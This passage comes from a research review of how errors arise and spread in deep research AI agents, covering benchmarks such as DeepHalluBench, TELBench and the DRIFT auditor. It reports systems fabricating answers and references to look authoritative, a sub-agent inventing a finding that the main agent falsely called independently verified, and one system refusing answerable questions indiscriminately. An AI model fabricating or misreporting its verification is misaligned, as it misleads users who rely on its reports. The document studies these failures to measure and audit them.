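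Finding out which pages are copies is harder. A program that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten. A system's design can also hide shared sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a search corpus or an upstream tool may provide much less evidence than three independent agents. In a system like LangChain's, where the supervisor receives only condensed answers, two sub-agents that read the same heat-pump blog could look like two independent sources.

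None of the pages about the boom copied the blog, but they are weak evidence of a boom because the agent found them by asking for its causes. Suppose such a query returns a page describing a boom 90% of the time when there was one and 80% of the time when there wasn't, because manufacturers routinely describe their markets as booming. The page's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so an agent that was 80% confident in the boom should become only 82% confident. If it treats the page as an ordinary independent source with a ratio of 4, its confidence rises to 94%.

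### How errors add up over a chain

The heat-pump error spread although the agent made no further mistakes. In a real run each step can also introduce an error of its own. If six steps each depend on the one before, each is right 90% of the time, and a wrong step always makes the next one wrong, the chance that the last step is right is

0.9^6 = 53%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the assumptions behind this calculation. Accuracy must be the same at every step, each step must succeed or fail independently, and the model must never correct itself. Under those assumptions, if p is the accuracy per step, the length at which the chance of an error-free run drops to s is

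H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at the seventh step, compared with the sixty-ninth at 99% accuracy. A fairly small improvement in single steps therefore makes a large difference to long runs, which is one reason a better backbone model can help a system that has no checks.

The assumption that agents never recover is too harsh for research. The heat-pump agent might notice the statistics office's figure and use it. Let x_t be the probability that step t is right, and suppose a step that starts from a wrong premise still comes out right 10% of the time. Then

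x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t + 0.1(1 − x_t) = 0.1 + 0.8x_t.

If the starting premise is correct, the chance that each step is right falls from 90% at the first step to 82%, 76%, 70%, 66% and then 63% at the sixth. The 63% includes runs in which an earlier step was wrong. The chance that all six steps are right is 53%, so some runs with a correct sixth step have false findings in their notes, and those findings may reach the report.

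The difference grows over a longer run. After 20 steps, the chance that the last step is correct is 12% without recovery and 51% with it. If p is the chance of a right step after a right one and r is the chance of a right step after a wrong one, the chance of a right step settles at r / (1 − p + r), which is 50% here. Halving the rate of new errors to 5% would raise it to 67%, and raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 50% would raise it to 83%. If regulation works, it largely affects r, the chance of recovery.

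An experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed that accuracy may not stay constant either. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them, on each turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the total properly, even if the total was already wrong. Any drop in accuracy therefore meant that the model was making more mistakes in the updates themselves, not just carrying forward a wrong total.

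The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the sums were wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors. They made more mistakes when it contained errors, and increasing model size didn't fix this.

Models that reason at length before answering were an exception. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current deep research systems usually run on such models, so they are probably less prone to imitating their own mistakes. But thinking does not protect against a false premise. An agent that starts from the wrong figure of 400,000 heat pumps can reason carefully and still arrive at a wrong forecast of a million.

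### What an error costs

A run's findings also depend on one another unevenly, which a chain where each step feeds only the next doesn't show. In the heat-pump notes, six findings rest on the sales figure, directly or through others: the growth rate, the forecast, the tipping point, the installer shortage and, say, two causes of the boom. If the sales figure is wrong and all six inherit the error, the run has seven false findings, whereas a mistake about the installer shortage produces only one because nothing else rests on it.

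This matters to an agent with limited time for checking. If each finding has a 10% chance of containing a new error, checking the sales figure prevents up to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 false findings on average, while checking the installer shortage prevents 0.1.

More work often depends on early findings because more of the run comes after them. But a false note from the first search affects nothing later if the agent never uses it again, and a late conclusion may shape the whole executive summary.

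### Separating inherited error from a longer context

An agent may get worse as a run goes on because it builds on its own mistakes, or because it has more text to deal with. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* by testing each step in two ways. The model worked either from its own earlier tool calls, including any mistakes, or from a history of comparable length in which the researchers had supplied correct calls.

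They defined p_t as the probability that step t is correct after a correct history, and g_t as the probability that it is correct after the model's own history. The net propagation loss is

L_t = 1 − g_t/p_t,

the share of the model's error-free performance that it loses to its earlier mistakes.

Each task was a chain of up to eight tool calls. Each tool took a whole number and returned another, using a formula hidden from the model. The model had to choose the next tool according to whether that number was odd or even, and pass the number on. A wrong choice therefore put a wrong number into the rest of the chain. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over the steps in tasks of each length.

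| Calls in the task | Correct with correct history | Correct with own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

As the tasks got longer, accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.543 with a correct history and to 0.174 with the model's own history. The longer context accounts for 0.157 of the total drop of 0.526, and inherited error accounts for the other 0.369, more than twice as much.

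The scoring made this loss as large as possible. A step counted as correct only if it matched the one correct chain, and because the formulas were hidden, a model could not work out the numbers in that chain after making an error. Across all the models, none of the 869 steps after an error was correct. Noorain and colleagues say a model that often corrected itself would have scored the same as one that never did.

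They therefore rescored the answers, counting a step as correct if it followed from the number the model actually had. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was only about 15% less accurate after an error than before one, though the uncertainty range was wide (2% to 27%). Most of its later errors came from starting with a wrong number, not from applying the rule much worse. The heat-pump forecast went wrong in the same way.

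Better models made few errors on these tasks, so they had little to pass on. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps. Llama 3.3 70B seemed unaffected by its earlier errors in tasks of four calls, but six of its seven errors there came on the last call, with no later calls to affect. In tasks of six calls, earlier errors reduced its performance by 19%, so a test that is too short can make a model look more robust than it is.

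Short tool chains resemble research only in part. The growth rate depends on the sales figure much as one tool call depends on another. But a research agent can still find the true number of heat pumps on the statistics office's website, while the tool chain offers no second source. The heat-pump agent's error also, in effect, leads it to collect more numbers that agree with the wrong one, which doesn't happen in the tool chain. A research run also has dozens of steps, and its findings are sentences that can be half right. The 68% loss is therefore good evidence that inherited error can outweigh the effect of a longer context, but a poor estimate of how much a deep research system loses.

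A model may fail to correct an error even when it has the information to do so. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. In 20 new runs, Serval changed the model's last answer around step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in every run and never corrected it, although all the records were still in its context and it could in principle have recounted them.

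When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Because the reminder was repeated, the test doesn't show whether a single correction would have been enough. The model was small, ran with thinking turned off and had a trivial task. Still, it had been accurate before the change because it continued from the previous number, and continuing the same way afterward preserved the error.

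### Why failed steps follow failed steps

In a benchmark closer to real research, an error in one step appears to carry into later steps almost every time. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark, DEEPSYNTH, which has 120 tasks that require an agent to gather official data and analyse it. In one task, the agent must find which South-East Asian countries' exports of telecommunications and computer services moved in the opposite direction to the region's total GDP. Experts wrote out the intermediate steps and the answer to each.

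On 40 of the tasks, Paul and colleagues had three models report a result after every step and scored each result from 0 to 100 by how well its values matched the experts'. They counted anything below 50 as a failure. After a failed step, the next step also failed 91–100% of the time. They concluded that early failures to find the data had led to failures throughout the rest of the work.

That may well have happened, but the figure can't establish it, because hard tasks produce long sequences of failures even without inherited error. If every step failed 95% of the time independently of the others, 95% of failed steps would still be followed by a failed step. The models were failing at about this rate. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three on the third step, averaged 3.9 out of 100 there. With an average that low, at most 8% of its third steps can have scored 50 or more, so at least 92% of all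 its third steps failed.

Other details weaken the case for a simple cascade. The models' final answers scored between 17 and 20, while their later steps scored close to zero. If the answers had depended entirely on those steps, they should have been just as bad. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no web access, so they couldn't look up the data they were asked for. GPT-5.2 could search and often found the right database, but reported that it couldn't open the files, which fails the step but doesn't pass on a false number.

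Showing that errors propagate requires comparing steps that follow a failure with steps that follow a success, on tasks of similar difficulty. A better test changes only the earlier step, as Noorain and colleagues did. Paul and colleagues ran one such experiment, in which they gave GPT-4.1 the experts' list of steps without the answers, and its overall score rose from 3.5 to 9.4. A poor plan was evidently part of the problem, but the model still failed at most of the work when it had a good plan.

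### Early differences and the final report

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, tested how randomness at individual steps of a research agent affects its final reports. They controlled the randomness with temperature, a setting that determines how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. They set the temperature to zero everywhere except in one part of the agent at one step, then compared the final reports. The part they varied either wrote queries, summarised pages or added new information to what the agent treats as known. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B and answered each of 20 questions ten times under each setting.

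Randomness at step 1 led to larger differences at the end than the same amount of randomness at step 3. With a moderate temperature, averaged over the three parts, two runs gave different answers 51% of the time when the randomness came in at step 1, 37% at step 2 and 32% at step 3. The findings and citations in the reports followed the same pattern, as did the results at a higher temperature.

The part that updates the agent's knowledge had the most influence overall. Findings also varied more than citations, averaging 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for citations. Zhai and colleagues take this to mean that runs use fairly similar sources but draw different findings from them. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, since matching web addresses is easier than deciding whether two sentences state the same finding.

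Randomness at step 1 sent runs to different answers, but it didn't make them less accurate on average than randomness at step 3. At the moderate temperature, the agent answered 44% of questions correctly when the randomness came at step 1 and 37% when it came at step 3. At the higher temperature, the figures were equal. The experiment supports the claim that early steps affect which answer a run reaches, but not that early errors do more damage than later ones. Evidence about errors has to come from other work, such as *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which traces later false claims to earlier ones in recorded runs of commercial systems.

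Reducing the variation may still help. On 20 questions from another set, Zhai and colleagues made the agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. In early steps, they also limited it to the queries that several independent drafts had in common. The average of their three measures of variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The gain in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions, but the agent didn't become more consistent by repeating one wrong answer.

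An early error can also shape a report without appearing in it. If the heat-pump agent drops the figure of 400,000 halfway through but keeps the installer shortage it inferred from that figure, the error still affects the report. The planted-document tests would miss this, because Zhu and colleagues counted only reports that endorsed the planted conclusion itself.

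## What recorded research runs show

Someone has to read the record of a run to find an error that shaped the report without appearing in it. Records are long, so researchers leave most of the reading to language models. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* introduces a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, and takes this approach with five commercial deep research products (from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba and xAI) and an open-source system from Salesforce. The researchers planted no false pages in the search results, so the benchmark catches errors that the agents made by themselves.

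### How DeepHalluBench chooses its questions

To find questions that provoke errors, the designers took 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks and ran two other open-source agents on all of them. They kept the 25 questions from each benchmark with the highest average error scores. They then wrote 25 more, each by changing one detail in an existing question so that it no longer had an answer. For example, one original question was to name the first footballer from his birth country to play in the English Premier League, with the clue that his star sign is Taurus. The designers changed Taurus to Scorpio, and no player fits that description. Half of the resulting 100 questions call for a report and half for a short answer.

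Because of this selection, the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions. The companies have also changed their products since the test, so the rates apply to earlier versions.

### How it checks a run

The products display their research on a web page as a mixture of reasoning and links. The designers' software turns this back into rounds of planning, searching and summarising. A language model then splits the summaries and final report into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and the plans into atomic actions, such as "search for last year's heat-pump sales". It also splits the user's question into a list of separate requirements. The 20 runs that people checked by hand contained about 286 claims and 155 actions per run.

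The benchmark distinguishes four types of error, including grounding errors, which are claims that their sources don't support. The checking software splits the retrieved pages into 15-sentence passages and selects the five that best match the claim. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another then compares these passages with the claim. If its confidence that a passage supports the claim exceeds 99%, the claim passes. Otherwise, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges whether the claim is supported.

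For a claim in the final report, the software first searches only the pages that the report cites for it. If they don't support the claim, it searches everything the agent retrieved. A claim with support somewhere else is misattributed, and a claim with no support anywhere is fabricated. Claims from earlier in the run get a second chance of a different kind. The software compares them with findings that have already passed, so that a reasonable inference doesn't count as a fabrication. With C standing for numbers of claims, the grounding error rate is

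H_G = (C_fabricated + C_misattributed) / C_total.

"Fabricated" here means only that the software found no support for the claim. The claim may still be true, for instance if the model learned it in training. A false claim passes if the agent copied it from a bad page, so the blog's figure of 400,000 heat pumps would count as well supported. DeepHalluBench therefore measures only the errors that agents introduce, not those they copy from their sources.

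A propagation error is a planned action that looks sensible but builds on an earlier false claim. A language model reads each action alongside the user's question, the previous actions and the relevant earlier findings, and decides whether this has happened. With A standing for numbers of actions, the rate is

H_P = A_propagation / A_total.

An intent error is a failure to research what the user asked. The benchmark measures the share of actions that stray from the question and, separately, the share of requirements that no action addresses.

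The last type, a noise-induced error, occurs when the agent retrieves relevant material but doesn't use it. The software groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance. Each ignored cluster adds a penalty of

S × N / R,

where S is the number of passages in it, R is its rank and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use. Suppose an agent ignores a cluster of four passages ranked second but uses six less relevant clusters. The penalty is 4 × 6 / 2 = 12. If the same cluster were ranked eighth and the agent used two below it, the penalty would be only 4 × 2 / 8 = 1. The total, divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, gives a score between 0 and 1.

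The claim checker agreed with human labels on 95.2% of claims in a test based on Wikipedia and 87.3% in a test based on scientific abstracts. No such tests existed for the other parts, so two annotators labeled the 20 runs and the designers used their labels to improve the prompts. Discrepancies fell from 71% of the units after the first round to about 4% after the third, and the remaining ones were all minor. Because the designers tuned the prompts on these same 20 runs, the checker probably makes more mistakes on new ones.

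### What the six systems got wrong

The table gives the results as percentages, with the score for unused material multiplied by 100. Grok's website doesn't show its plans, so three of its entries are missing.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Relevant material unused | Actions off the question | Requirements neglected | Actions built on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
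| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen had almost the same total rate of grounding errors (22–23%), but the mix of error types differed. OpenAI's system was the best at citing the right page but the second worst for claims with no support at all. Salesforce's system left the smallest amount of relevant material unused, which the designers attribute to its narrower searches, but it also neglected more of the user's requirements than any other system.

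The short-answer questions show what the systems do when they can't find an answer. Gemini rejected none of the 25 impossible questions. Salesforce's system rejected 80% of them but got none of the 25 answerable questions right, so its caution was indiscriminate. OpenAI's system got 28% of each kind right. When a run failed with no earlier error detected, Salesforce's system tended to say that it had found nothing, while the commercial systems often made up an answer at the end. Some false conclusions therefore don't come from an earlier error, or at least not from one that the checker could detect.

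### Is propagation rare?

The designers call error propagation "relatively rare overall" but, based on a different count, also describe a "domino effect" in which errors depend strongly on earlier ones.

H_P counts only planned actions. A Gemini run with 286 claims and 155 actions, the averages from the hand-checked runs, would have about 31 fabricated claims but only about two actions based on false claims. If the heat-pump agent had invented its sales figure, H_P would count the agent's search for the causes of the boom. It would leave out the false growth rate, the forecast and the supposed tipping point, because these are claims. Many errors can therefore spread from claim to claim even when H_P is low.

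The propagation rate is also too small for the checker to measure well. All five measured rates are below 2%, but the checker and the annotators differed on about 4% of units even after tuning. Qwen's rate of 1.8% and Perplexity's of 0.2% are therefore only weak evidence that Qwen propagates errors more often.

The evidence for the domino effect comes from a graph of dependencies among errors. The designers could draw it only for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce because the other systems reveal too little of their intermediate work. The graph links a false claim to each action built on it and to any later false claim it textually entails, meaning that anyone who accepted the earlier claim would have to accept the later one.

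One claim can entail another even if the agent didn't derive the second from the first. "The country sold 400,000 heat pumps last year" entails "the country sold more than 300,000 heat pumps last year", but the agent may have got the second claim by misreading another page, or the model may have produced both from the same false memory. A link in the graph is therefore a possible dependency, as the designers describe it.

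The graph can also miss real dependencies. Growth of 150% doesn't entail a shortage of installers, so the graph wouldn't link those claims even if the agent inferred one directly from the other. It also leaves out accurate findings that the agent looked for only because of an error. DeepHalluBench used only finished runs, so it couldn't test for causation by correcting an earlier step, the way Noorain and colleagues did with tool calls.

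### When the errors begin

Each run was divided into three equal stages. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage. Salesforce's system had fewer such errors early on, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last stage. Using a stronger backbone model hardly changed this pattern.

The 57% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error that leads to another has to come before it. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the chance of the earlier one falling in the first third would be

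1 − (2/3)² = 56%.

So a figure just above 57% could arise even if early claims were no more likely to cause problems than later ones. The comparison with Salesforce's system is more informative because the same method produced a different pattern there.

For the short-answer questions, the designers also used a language model to identify the earliest error responsible for each wrong answer, ignoring errors that the agent later abandoned. In most systems, the error identified was usually a fabricated claim in a summary written partway through the run. This suggests that summarising is a weak point, but the errors were identified by a model in hindsight, and nobody tested whether correcting them would have led to the right answer.

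### Early and repeated material

An early error lasts longer if the agent makes little use of what it reads later. In DeepHalluBench, the number of retrieved passages that supported any of the agent's claims dropped sharply in later stages. Its designers call this the anchor effect and suggest that agents stop attending to new information once early findings fill the context.

Some of the decline may be harmless. An agent that already has last year's sales figure doesn't need another page that gives it. But the score for unused relevant material also tended to rise in the later stages, even when the agents were retrieving more relevant pages, which is harder to explain by their already having enough information.

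In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents adopted planted falsehoods about twice as often when they appeared in the last search as in the first. This seems to conflict with the anchor effect, but those late documents answered the user's question outright, while the anchor effect describes agents' average use of everything they retrieve, much of which is less directly useful.

Agents also made more use of material that appeared repeatedly. In every system, the clusters they used were larger on average than the ones they ignored (4.0 passages against 2.5 for Gemini). Large clusters might be more relevant, so a second comparison included only the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run. Across all systems, agents ignored 84% of small clusters and 74% of large ones. Among clusters with almost identical relevance scores, a used cluster was larger than an ignored one about 60% of the time,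 where 50% would mean that size made no difference.

The designers call this homogeneity bias and conclude that agents prefer repeated evidence. But they counted a cluster as used if the agent used even one of its passages, and a large cluster has more passages to use. An agent that used each passage with a probability of 10%, regardless of repetition, would ignore 90% of single-passage clusters but only 0.9^4 = 66% of clusters with four passages. That gap is larger than the measured one, so the result could occur without any preference for repetition.

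Either way, a widely repeated claim is more likely to get into the notes than an equally relevant one that appears once. In the heat-pump case, the agent may find the blog's false figure early, on several sites that copied it, and the statistics office's correct figure late, in a single passage. Both patterns then make the correct figure less likely to replace the false one in the notes. If the early, popular figure were true and the late one false, the same patterns would help keep the error out.

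### Ignored contradictions

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists a similar fault called "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", in which an agent fails to reconcile conflicting sources and relies on early or prominent ones. The paper's other two categories for deep research are synthesis hallucination, in which the agent fills gaps in the evidence with unsupported content, and goal drifting, in which it loses sight of the user's instructions.

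GPT-5 looked for these faults in two systems' runs on the same 100 tasks. A run could have more than one.

| Fault | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |

The systems used different backbone models as well as different designs, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

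In Step Deep Research, synthesis hallucination was about as common in runs with contradiction neglect (18 of 23, or 78%) as in runs without it (62 of 77, or 81%). Yu and colleagues point to the runs with both faults as a sign of cascading failure, but these counts don't support that, because synthesis hallucination was so common that the two faults would often coincide by chance. In Open Deep Research, nine of the ten runs with contradiction neglect also had synthesis hallucination, compared with 16 of the other 90. This association is much stronger, but it rests on ten runs and doesn't show which fault came first.

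The same paper covers deep search agents, which look for a specific answer rather than write a report. These agents often recovered from mistakes in using their tools, such as typing a web address into a search box. On GAIA, the small open model MiroThinker-30B made this kind of error or met an obstacle, such as a blocked page, in 72% of its steps, yet it solved 63% of the tasks. On BrowseComp, it had such problems in only 25% of its steps but solved just 17% of the tasks. An agent can often tell that a tool call has failed because it gets an error message or no useful results, whereas it gets no such signal when its notes contain a false finding.

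GPT-5-mini ended its search before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark. GPT-5.4 also stopped too soon in *DRNOISE*.

### Invented support

A much larger collection of reports also points to invented content as a common fault. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, FINDER, and a classification of failures, DEFT. FINDER has 100 research tasks, which experts rewrote from DeepResearch Bench with more detailed instructions, and 419 checklist items for judging the reports. DEFT is based on about 1,000 reports from various systems. Five language models proposed labels for what had gone wrong, the team merged these into 51 concepts, and three experts helped refine the concepts into 14 types of failure.

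Writing the report accounted for 39% of failures, retrieving and handling information for 33%, and reasoning and planning for 28%. The most common type, at 19%, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers unsupported terms, methods or references that make a report look professional. Gathering too little information came second at 16%. These two types tended to occur together, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as poor retrieval leading to confident invention. That is plausible, since an agent with gaps in its evidence still has to fill the sections the user asked for. But a correlation can't show which failure came first, and a hard topic could cause both.

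Only 9% of the failures were failures of verification, in which the agent didn't cross-check important or conflicting information. But a count of failures by type gives little idea of how many a check would have prevented. If an agent invents a statistic and never checks it, for example, a reader of the report sees the invented statistic and may well label the failure as fabrication.

### Reports that go beyond the record

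The reverse approach starts with a report's conclusions and looks for their origins in the run. MiroMind's *MiroEval* (2026) did this for 13 systems. A language model extracted the main findings from each run's visible record and from the finished report, then compared them in both directions. One score measures how fully the run's findings appear in the report, and the other measures how well the report's findings trace back to the run. Both scores are judges' ratings out of 100, so they can't be read as percentages of sentences.

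On the 70 text-only tasks, the systems scored between 59.6 and 87.0 for carrying findings into the report and between 36.8 and 63.3 for traceability. Every system scored lower on traceability, by 20 to 34 points. For example, OpenAI's system scored 83.6 and 59.0, and Claude's scored 81.0 and 47.1. MiroMind's MiroThinker-H1 scored highest on both measures, but this ranking calls for some caution because MiroMind also designed the test. The gap between the two measures is less open to this suspicion, since MiroThinker-H1 also scored 24 points lower on traceability.

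*MiroEval* gives three possible reasons for the gap. The system may have invented the untraceable material, derived it without writing down the steps, or recorded the steps where users can't see them. The companies decide how much of a run to display, so an incomplete record can make a well-supported conclusion look invented. DeepHalluBench has the same problem, because its checker would label a claim fabricated if the supporting page were missing from the visible record. If a false conclusion matches nothing in the record, an outsider can't tell whether it came from an earlier error or first arose when the system wrote the report.

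## Finding the first wrong claim and undoing what rests on it

The step that caused a failure can be hard to find even in a complete record of a run, because the visible mistake may come much later. One agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players' breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the month the referee gained international status. It settled early on the final of the 2021 UK Championship without checking it against all the clues. It then looked up the scores, called the match a strong candidate and searched repeatedly for the date the referee gained that status. It also matched the clue about the loser to Zhao Xintong, who turned professional in 2016, although Zhao had won the match.

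Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had language models look for the errors in this run. Most models that only read it through flagged the mix-up between winner and loser but missed the early choice of match. Correcting the mix-up alone would have helped little, because the agent was already collecting facts to fit the match it had chosen. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, calls this premature commitment, in which the agent settles on an interpretation so early that it shuts out useful revision. The run can still look coherent because everything that follows fits that interpretation.

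An audit also has to avoid flagging harmless steps. Before the agent chose the 2021 final, it had considered and dropped other players and another tournament. Research consists largely of such failed searches and tentative guesses. If an auditor counted each one as an error, the error that mattered would be hard to find, and an agent trained to avoid them all would explore less. A guess such as "perhaps it was the 2021 final" becomes harmful when the agent stops comparing matches and searches only for that match's referee.

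Tests of error-finding differ in which step they look for. Of those that *LongRCA Bench* (2026) compares, some target the earliest decisive error, while others target the point where failure becomes inevitable or the first observable sign of trouble. In the snooker run, the choice of match was the decisive error and the mix-up over the loser was the most visible sign. Repairing the notes requires finding the decisive error, because anything that rests on it may also have to be removed.

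### Marking the errors in 2,790 runs

Wang, Feng and their co-authors gave 465 questions from GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp to two open-source agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent. Each framework attempted every question once with each of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 2,790 runs. The questions have short answers, so the runs involve the searching and reasoning of deep research but don't produce a long cited report.

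They then divided each run into spans, which are series of consecutive steps with one local aim, such as checking a candidate. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is searching for, which candidates it is considering or which condition it is checking. Retries and reworded queries with the same aim stay in the same span.

A span counts as an error if the agent introduces, relies on, strengthens or finalises a bad judgment that affects its path to the answer. The judgment may be mistaken, unsupported, contradicted by evidence or premature. Failed searches, tentative hypotheses, tool faults and mistakes the agent recovers from don't count. Two language models from different families proposed error spans for each run. Two human experts, from a pool of seven, then checked the proposals against the full record, changed or added labels and settled disagreements. Each of the seven spent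 more than 300 hours on this.

The experts found at least one error in 1,890 runs (67.7%). They found errors in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. These figures imply that about half of all runs failed. Runs with at least one error failed about 73% of the time, compared with about 4% for runs with none. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the experts could see the correct answer and may have searched harder for errors in runs they knew had failed.

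In one run, the agent had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the siege of Leningrad within two years. A sub-agent reported finding a historian with exactly seven such talks, but the record contains no searches by that sub-agent. The main agent accepted the claim and added that it had independently confirmed all the other clues. The title was right, so the run would pass a test that checks only final answers. A cited report would include the invented verification, and the user might rely on it.

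Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans where the agent searched, 60.5% of those where it made a decision (comparing, rejecting or selecting candidates) and 51.8% of those where it wrote its final answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how agents commit to information rather than from the search itself. But part of this contrast comes from the labelling rules, which don't count a poor search as an error until the agent relies on its results. The figures are a good reason to check claims when the agent commits to them, but they don't show that the searches were sound.

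Every error span also received one of 18 fault labels. Three language models described what was wrong with each span, software grouped the descriptions, and people merged and separated the groups. The faults fall into six families:

- misreading or failing to check a condition in the question
- drifting from the goal or searching among the wrong candidates
- accepting unsupported claims or misusing sources
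- attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing
- making mistakes in extraction or calculation
- clinging to an early idea or losing control of the process

Agents searched among the wrong candidates mostly during retrieval, misread conditions mostly around decisions, and made evidence faults mostly around verification and the final answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with any of several rarer faults, including skipped checks, wrong candidates and sticking to an early idea. This makes sense because a claim without visible support may still be true, but an agent choosing among the wrong candidates can't reach the right answer.

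TELBench, the test built from these runs, contains 600 easy and 400 hard runs, averaging about 12 spans each. It includes only runs where the record itself reveals the error and has enough harmless spans to make the error hard to find. The auditor receives only the question and the text of the spans, and lists the spans it considers errors. Every run contains at least one error, so the scores don't measure how often an auditor would flag an error in a run that has none.

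### Auditing claims with DRIFT

DRIFT, an auditing program by the same team, tracks the claims that an agent comes to treat as true instead of judging each span separately. A short version of the heat-pump run shows how it works.

| Span | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for sales figures; two queries find nothing useful |
| 2 | Finds official sales of 160,000 for two years ago, and notes that a blog puts last year "perhaps at 400,000" |
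| 3 | Takes 400,000 as last year's sales and calculates growth of 150% |
| 4 | Searches for the causes of the boom and finds a page on a new subsidy |
| 5 | Opens the statistics office's page, which gives 200,000 for last year, and dismisses the figure as provisional |
| 6 | Reports growth of 150% caused by the subsidy |

A language model builds a **claim ledger** by reading the whole run and listing the few claims that could change the answer, preferably three to five. For each claim, it records the wording, the span that introduces it, the span where it first affects the research, the later spans that use it, its type, and its status, which ranges from exploratory to finalised. Here the ledger would show that the 400,000 first appears in span 2 as a possibility, affects the work from span 3 onward, and ends up in the report. It would also list the claims that the official figure is provisional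 and that the subsidy caused the boom.

The **support check** is a second call to the model that compares each claim with the evidence in the run and labels its support direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Support for the 400,000 figure is conflicting, because the blog gives it and the statistics office contradicts it. Support is missing for the claim that the official figure is provisional. Support for the subsidy claim is weak, because the page shows that the subsidy exists but not that it raised sales. The prompt allows this step to flag too many claims as suspect, and later steps filter them.

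**Specialist checks.** DRIFT sends each doubtful claim to one or more auditors that specialize in entities, conditions in the question, evidence, search coverage, calculations or the process. The calculation auditor would find nothing wrong with the growth rate. The evidence auditor would confirm the problem with the 400,000 figure and assign it to span 3, where the agent first treats the figure as settled. An auditor can also drop a suspicion, for instance if the agent later abandoned the claim.

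The last step, dependency tracing, marks the spans that commit to a harmful claim, reuse it or put it in the final answer. In this run those are spans 3, 5 and 6. DRIFT would leave span 1 unmarked because failed searches aren't errors, span 2 because its note is tentative, and span 4 because it only gathers material.

Without span 5, DRIFT would probably miss the false sales figure, because the blog would directly support the 400,000, the arithmetic would be right, and nothing in the run would contradict either. DRIFT checks claims only against the record, so it shares this weakness with DeepHalluBench's checker.

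### How often the auditors find the first error

The table gives first-error accuracy on TELBench, the percentage of runs in which the earliest span an auditor flagged was the one experts identified as the first error. Wang, Feng and colleagues adapted Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, for auditing.

| Model | Plain prompt | Codex | Claude Code | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
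| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 19.9 |

DRIFT did better at finding error spans in general. Precision, P, is the share of flagged spans that really are errors, and recall, R, is the share of errors that the auditor flags. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

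DRIFT's average F1 was 48–55%, compared with 22–34% for the plain prompt. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 percentage points in finding both error spans and first errors, but only F1 improved that much; first-error accuracy rose by 4–13 points.

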